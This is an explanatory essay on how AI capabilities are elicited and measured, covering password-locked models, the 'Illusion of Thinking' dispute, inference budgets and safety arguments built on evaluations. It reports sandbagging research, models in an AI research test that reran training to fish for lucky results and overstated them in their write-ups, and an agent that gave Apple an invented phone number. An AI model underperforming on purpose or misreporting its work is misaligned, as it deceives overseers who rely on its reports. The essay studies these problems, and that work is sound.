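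If researchers still disagree about which conditions are fair, they can test people under several and publish all the results, as Microsoft did with its 22% and 36%. Readers who care about unaided knowledge can use the lower figure, and those comparing the system with a doctor who has reference books can use the higher.

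## Did the test bring out what the model can do?

In 2022, AI models went from trailing people to beating them on many of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, largely because researchers changed how they prompted the models. *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun et al., 2022) created this set by selecting 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. No published model result had matched the average human rater on any of the 23.

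Earlier testers had put a few solved examples in the prompt and asked for the answer straight away. Suzgun and colleagues added written reasoning to the examples, and the models then reasoned in writing before answering. With this prompting, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex on 17.

Codex averaged about 57% when it answered directly and 74% when it reasoned first, while the human raters averaged 68%. A tester who had asked only for direct answers would have concluded that Codex was worse than the average rater. Even when it reasoned first, Codex was well behind the best raters, who averaged about 94%.

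Writing out its steps helps a model because it does a limited amount of computation for each token. Suppose three people hold a red, a blue and a green ball and swap them six times. To say in one word who ends up with the red ball, a model has to follow all six swaps at once. If it writes down who holds what after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

### What testers can change

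The prompt is only one part of elicitation. Suppose a test asks a model to find the error in a company's accounts. Each of the testers' choices could hide an ability the model has:

| Choice | How it could hide the ability |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions don't mention which country's accounting rules apply |
| Answer format | The model must reply with one number and no working |
| Tools | The model has no spreadsheet or calculator |
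| Attempts | Only the first answer counts, though the model would notice its slip on a second look |
| Further training | The model has never seen accounts in this layout, and a few examples would be enough |
| Budget | The test ends before the model has read all the invoices |

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much such changes improve performance. They expressed each improvement as a multiple of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a better prompt raises a model's score as much as five times the training compute would, the prompt has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

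One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain from the tools on those benchmarks was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

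Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks and made the model about ten times as expensive to run. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a second model choose the best had a gain above 26, at 200 times the running cost. Any extra training usually took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

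Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. A calculator also improves only some tasks, whereas more training tends to improve nearly all. Their figures date from 2023. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without being asked, so forgetting to request step-by-step reasoning probably lowers a model's score less than it did then.

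### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

Normally nobody knows how much ability a test has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. They knew how much ability there was to recover because they could measure how well each model did with the password.

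Further training on good answers worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also restored the model's ability on other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

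The method worked less well when the examples came from a weaker model. The locked model became better than the weaker model but never reached its own full ability, however many examples it received. If the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, they could let the model try repeatedly and reward its successes. This often recovered most of the ability, provided the initial examples were not too bad.

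Superhuman abilities are especially hard to bring out because no person can write an example at that level. Testers have to reward good answers instead, and they can't always recognise them.

A newer method intervenes on selected circuits inside the model instead of retraining it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on eleven password-locked models, the method did as well as further training. On three models that another team had locked, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the hidden ability. It was unreliable on one general reasoning model, whose writing also became less fluent.

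These experiments show that elicitation can work, but they may make it look easier than it is. The researchers added most of the locks by training finished models a little further, and a similar amount of training may remove such a lock more easily than it would bring out an ability the model has never used. Greenblatt and colleagues could not study natural cases systematically because so few are known. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

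### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that the best reasoning models failed completely once a puzzle became complex enough. They used four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

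The models had to list every move, and one wrong move counted as failure. They solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight disks. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

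Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the tests. It made three main objections:

1. Long answers don't fit. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks exceeds the limit of 64,000 tokens. Some models had also stopped early and written that they did not want to make the answer too long.
2. Some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, nobody can solve it for six or more pairs, but the models scored zero for failing.
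3. Models could solve large puzzles in another format. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen acknowledged that the number of trials was small.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but stood by their other results. A full Tower of Hanoi solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

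*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, tested both explanations on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, the study asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, puzzles that can be solved but leave very few safe moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) adds that models in its own Tower of Hanoi tests never cut their answers short.

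The objection about unsolvable puzzles was therefore right, and output limits explain failures on the largest towers but not on towers of eight disks. A small chance of error on each move explains some of the other failures. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. This looks like a sudden collapse even though the model is equally good at every move. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

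Later that year, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they gave several fresh copies of a model only the information needed for that move. Each copy proposed a move, and the system accepted one once it had *k* more votes than any other. It also discarded answers with warning signs, such as a wrong format.

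If each copy is right with probability *p*, its errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 99% and *k* = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million moves, so the system would finish the puzzle about a third of the time. With *k* = 4, it would finish 99% of the time. Relatively small models that were not trained to reason at length were good enough.

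This result makes a fundamental barrier much less plausible, but it doesn't show that the original models could have done the same unaided, because people had divided the task into steps and designed the voting. Shojaee and colleagues would also object to Lawsen's programs. They compare a model that uses software to a student who uses it in an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see the student's reasoning.

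The results still support a narrower finding, that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when they carried out long procedures by themselves. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues did not give people the same puzzles, so the results provide little evidence about how the models compare with people.

### What a larger budget buys

Testers also have to decide when to stop a model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the usual limits on five benchmarks and let six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, submit as many as 999 answers per attempt. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the benefit varied greatly:

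| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

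The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. In half of the attempts, feedback also told the model whether each answer was right, so it could keep guessing until it succeeded. Without this feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. Even that overstates the benefit to a user, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, and a user would not know which answer to believe.

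Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones mostly kept improving. A benchmark that keeps the same small budget for years can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

### Open-world evaluations

Benchmarks usually have a small budget for each task because they contain many tasks. Spending $1,000 on each of 300 tasks would cost $300,000 per model. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose testing models on a few long, realistic tasks instead and studying closely what happens. They argue that a single success can show that something is possible, although measuring average performance requires a large sample.

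Open-world evaluations also let people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. A benchmark might record a failure when a website requires an AI agent to prove that it is human. In an open-world evaluation, a person can complete the check, record that they did so and let the agent continue.

In the first experiment, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved the app ten days later.

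People intervened five times. Four interventions were unavoidable because Apple's rules required a person or the software running the agent had crashed. The fifth could have been avoided, since the agent asked for help finding login details it had already received.

The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25 of that. The agent spent almost all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, it reorganised these checks without being told to, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

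The logs also contained problems that a record of success alone would have hidden. The agent gave Apple an invented phone number, and the app has a sound switch that does nothing. One successful run doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, and it is a poor way to rank models because a second run might go differently. Many people can publish a simple app, so the experiment is evidence of breadth and speed, not of superhuman quality.

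OpenAI used far more tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that the equations can break down. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is 13,000 times the largest token budget that McFadyen and colleagues allowed for a FrontierMath problem, even without counting the text the agents read.

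*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

Besides spending money, staff elicited the model's ability by guiding the agents. They gave different groups different versions of the problem. When about 100 agents solved a related problem in which the fluid has no viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's choice of direction was influenced by his unpublished work,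 which OpenAI denies having seen.

The proof therefore shows what the model could do with thousands of copies, a very large budget and skilled guidance. A benchmark that gave one copy ten million tokens might well have recorded a failure. However, models have also failed some tests that gave them large budgets.

### Can poor elicitation excuse every failure?

When a model fails a test, someone can always argue that a better prompt or a larger budget would have worked. Greenblatt and colleagues concede that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt nobody has tried might work. Without some limit on which prompts and budgets count, the claim that a model has a hidden ability could never be proved wrong.

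The claim that a test hid what a model can do becomes testable when someone names the obstacle. Lawsen blamed unsolvable puzzles and long answers, so other researchers could remove both. The model then solved large River Crossing puzzles but still failed at the Tower of Hanoi. A failure that persists after testers remove the suspected obstacle is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than the original failure.

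There also has to be a limit on how much help counts as elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating French words into English. Telling the model to imitate a professional translator may bring out an ability it already has, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies the ability. The same applies to training. A model that succeeds after one example very probably had the ability already, but a model that succeeds after a million may have learned it from them.

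A failed test is also stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the testers' methods are better at bringing abilities out. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and their methods would bring it out 90% of the time if the model had it. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If their methods would work only 30% of the time, it falls only to about 41%. Testers can estimate this success rate using password-locked models, although natural abilities may be harder to bring out.

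Another sign that a model lacks an ability is that more effort stops raising its score. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information. More reasoning changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by −1.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to +0.7. Combining three runs changed it by −0.2 points with consensus and +0.5 points with majority vote. Even choosing the best of three runs for every task, which requires knowing the right answers, added only 4.5 points.

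*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that had to train other models. On the hardest benchmark in the study, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could easily be chance. The extra tokens helped the agents refine their original strategy but not find a better one.

A flat curve can mislead if testers increase only one thing. On HealthBench, a larger token budget added almost nothing, but letting models submit several answers and keeping the best added about 14 points. A curve can also flatten because a model has little left to gain. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, and both the oldest and the newest stopped improving. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude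 Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

The evidence that a model lacks an ability is therefore strongest when the model fails with different prompts, suitable tools and a few good examples, its results stop improving well below the maximum, and the same methods succeed on comparable abilities that researchers know are present. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the methods the testers tried. The *InfoOrgBench* results support the claim that GPT-5.6 Terra gains little from more reasoning or from voting over three runs, but they do not rule out a gain from further training.

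## Is AI ability more often underestimated or overestimated?

People who say that AI is underestimated may mean that it improved faster than people expected, or that models can already do more than their test scores suggest. Test scores that beat a forecast don't show whether the tests are accurate, just as a reading of 20 degrees when the forecast was 15 doesn't show whether the thermometer is accurate.

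### Forecasts have mostly been too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18. These are some of the forecasts:

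| Forecast | By whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Three-hour tasks completed 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | most forecasters | April 2026 |
| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
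| A famous open mathematics problem solved in about 2054 | median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On the curve that progress tends to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. If someone sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects 6% next, their forecast will be much too low.

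Some forecasts of AI progress were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a very fast route to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

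Cotra's January 2026 forecast of AI progress was out of date within weeks. The best model on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours at the time, and she expected about 24 hours by the end of the year. By February, the estimate was about 12 hours. That was 1.3 doublings from five hours, out of the 2.3 needed to reach 24, so more than half of the growth she had expected in a year had already happened. She then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

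Most of the outcomes in these comparisons are themselves test results, so they can't be used to check whether the tests are accurate. If leaked answers inflated the FrontierMath scores, Todd's forecast might have been about right for real ability even though it looked far too low. If the test missed some ability, his forecast was even further off than he thought. Revenue is a more independent measure, and it suggests that customers found models more useful than forecasters expected. But revenue also depends on prices and marketing, and it can't be used to work out whether a score of 60% should have been 70%.

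Cotra's account contains some separate evidence about tests. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), which would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. These projects were specified in unusual detail, so they are evidence that the horizon understates what agents can do when they are told exactly what to build.

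### Why scores can be too high

The best-known cause of inflated scores is contamination. A model trained on a test item can recall an answer it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve half the problems of a certain kind, a fifth of a benchmark's items were in its training data, and it gets 95% of those right. It will score 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%, nine percentage points above its real ability.

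Researchers can measure this effect by writing new items of the same difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the original problems tended to lose more accuracy, as one would expect if they had memorised some of the originals. The leading models of the time lost little accuracy.

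Contamination can seriously inflate a weak model's score, but it matters less for a strong model, because a leaked answer adds nothing if the model would have solved the item anyway. It also can't explain how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before.

Developers can inflate a score without leaking any test questions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to coaching a high school student for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The student gets better at the kinds of questions on the exam but may learn little else. They add that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

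Automated tests can overestimate AI's programming ability. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these repairs, even after METR adjusted for variation in maintainers' decisions. If the same rate held for a model that scores 80% on the benchmark, maintainers would accept only about 40% of its repairs. The AI agents couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as human programmers normally can, so some of the rejected repairs may have needed only small changes.

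OpenAI found that the tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject some correct fixes. The benchmark can therefore understate how often a model fixes the bug and overstate how often it writes code that a project would accept.

A benchmark can also fail to measure what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review led by the Oxford Internet Institute, examined construct validity in 445 articles on benchmarks from leading conferences. According to the institute's summary, about half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas such as reasoning or harmlessness without clearly defining them, and only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. A badly defined test can score a model too high, or too low by penalizing it for something irrelevant, and a comparison without statistics can also mislead in either direction. The review is strong evidence that many scores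 mean less than people think, but weaker evidence that most of them are too high.

To get closer to real work, the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on its marking criteria. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two that led its own index of benchmark results.

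### Two attempts to have models do AI research

The strongest recent evidence of overestimation comes from research, where a good result is hard to define in advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose it because two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had finished training too early to have seen it. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and a good existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

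GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time. A more generous reading would put it at 35%, but the method made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying techniques the model had already learned.

A reader who relied on the two models' write-ups would have overestimated both, because the models presented their results as better than they were. Both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. If a method has no effect and chance alone moves each run's score by about one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better, on average, than the method really is. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training).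 It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

GPT-6 Astra got the best score in a later round of the same test, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. The model searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built a partial version of the method without mentioning where the idea came from. Even so, it did not match the original.

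SDPO is a high baseline, because Epoch AI picked a method that was already known to work. Many human researchers with the same budget would presumably also have failed to match it, so the test can't show whether the models are worse than a typical researcher. It does show that they could not produce a strong new method on demand.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personalities that a language model can adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that new data differ from the data it has learned from. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers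 who had written the original papers, and so knew the subject unusually well, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but chose an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. The agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though neither paper met their own standard.

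The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed people to fix only one technical fault. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The same collaborators' median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, but their doubts about the research were justified.

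The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than a stranger. Two papers are a very small sample. But AI reviewers, including a copy of the agent's own model, had raised many of the same objections, and a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same faults. Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results. The agents gave up attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, so a model that does poor research does not always oversell it.

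### Which error is likelier for which task?

People can overestimate and underestimate the same model at the same time. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved. Yet it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Someone who looked only at the software results might have expected it to manage such a project, but could not have learned from them how much harder a piece of software it could write.

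The following division is an inference from the documented cases. No study has compared the two errors across a representative sample of tasks.

| Kind of task | Likelier error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People seldom do it, so few think to test it | Underestimation | Recognising an author from a short passage |
| A program can check the answer, but the available tasks are too easy | Underestimation | Claude Mythos 5 on software |
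| Success takes a budget far above the usual test's | Underestimation | The Navier–Stokes problem |
| The items or their solutions are public | Overestimation | SWE-bench Verified |
| The test checks only part of what the job requires | Overestimation | Repairs that pass the tests but that maintainers reject |
| The work is open-ended, and people rely on the model's own account of it | Overestimation | Epoch AI's attempt to have models invent a training method |

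METR found that models are worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding, which fits the last rows. The lack of large economic effects despite high benchmark scores also fits them, although companies may just need time to adopt a new technology.

Whether AI ability is more often underestimated or overestimated depends on which tasks one counts. Everyday office jobs would probably produce many overestimates, since people would infer success at the whole job from tests of its easier parts, while narrow tasks with checkable answers would probably produce more underestimates. For narrow tasks, the balance is likely to shift further towards underestimation as models improve, because more tests become too easy and leaked answers add less to the scores.

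### What safety arguments assume

Whether a test underestimates or overestimates ability matters most when a low score is used as evidence that a model is safe. AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and state what precautions the company will take once a model has them. A company can argue that a model is safe because its safeguards would stop it from doing harm, because its training has given it harmless aims, or because it isn't able to do serious harm. Tests of ability support the last argument.

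In October 2026, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

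An invented example shows why an argument of this kind is sensitive to an overlooked ability. Suppose a model will attempt something harmful, and that it succeeds only if it has the necessary ability and the safeguards fail. The chance of harm is then the product of the two probabilities:

| Chance that the model has the ability | Safeguards fail half the time | Safeguards fail 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
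| 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.2% |

If testers put the chance at 1% when a better test would have put it at 20%, the risk in both columns is 20 times as high as they think. The risk is still only 0.2% with strong safeguards, but it is 10% with weak ones, where the mistake about ability has removed most of the protection.

In 2025, METR cited the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 as one reason it thought a serious problem with that model was unlikely. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, and added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or "dramatic new capability demonstrations". Such a record is reasonable evidence that a model lacks abilities users would stumble on and talk about, but much weaker evidence that it lacks abilities nobody thinks to try. For example,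 users found the chess skill of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct within a day, but GPT-2's lead over people at predicting text went unmeasured for three years.

The safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but its listed limitations include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes. The report also covers the risk that AI will automate AI research. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rates this risk as low, but with less confidence, because models have saturated its best task-based tests.

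In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Better access did not resolve the question, because much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

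An overlooked ability would not necessarily defeat such an argument. A long act of sabotage requires many skills, including planning and judgement, and a model that is brilliant at writing code can still fail because it lacks the others. The research experiments suggest that judgement was models' weakest skill in 2026. But a person can supply the skills a model lacks. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that testing AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse, such as designing biological weapons, because the danger comes from a person and a model working together. A model's failure to complete such a project alone therefore gives limited reassurance about what a determined user could do with it.

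### What overestimation costs

If testers wrongly conclude that a model has a dangerous ability, its developer may delay a useful product or pay for unnecessary precautions. Repeated false alarms could also make people ignore a correct warning. But these harms are easier to reverse than a catastrophe, so safety testers have good reason to prefer a false alarm to missing a dangerous ability.

The same preference would be a mistake for abilities that people rely on. A hospital that overrates a diagnostic system may miss diseases that its doctors would have caught. A laboratory that trusts its agents' write-ups will build on methods that don't work, and one that rechecks everything will use up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

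Overestimation can also weaken safety measures directly, because AI companies use models to monitor other models. Suppose a company believes its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions when it catches only 60%. The monitor then misses eight in 20 harmful actions instead of the one in 20 the company expects. If the company has also reduced human review because the monitor seemed good, people may not notice the seven additional misses.

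## How can ability beyond the human range be measured?

People cannot reliably grade work that is better than their own, so a test of superhuman ability needs another way to judge answers. Researchers have tried four methods: checking answers against later events or with a proof checker, comparing systems with one another, looking for contradictions in a system's answers, and having models write the questions and try to find errors in each other's solutions.

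### Forecasts

Questions about the future can show that a model forecasts better than every person, because the outcomes do not depend on what people expected. The answers also cannot have been in the model's training data. Text-prediction loss can also measure ability beyond the human range, since the text itself supplies each answer.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses only questions whose outcomes are still unknown when forecasts are submitted. Half of the 500 questions in each round concern data series such as share prices, and the other half come from platforms such as Polymarket, where people's bets produce a price that serves as a probability. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

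The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, behind superforecasters at 0.081, though models had already overtaken the general public.

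In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had caught up with superforecasters. The top-ranked system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

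The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, on different questions from those the newest systems answered, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating their forecasts, whereas the 2024 group worked largely alone. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

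Everyone who answered the market questions could also see a recent market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, calculated what a forecaster would score by repeating that price. The benchmark reports an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which higher is better. These were the adjusted figures for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
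| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| The institute's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than always answering 50%. Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 of them did demonstrably worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of entries, which was needed because a few out of 527 will look good by luck. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. A respectable score on market questions can therefore come mostly from the crowd's forecast, which the market price reflects.

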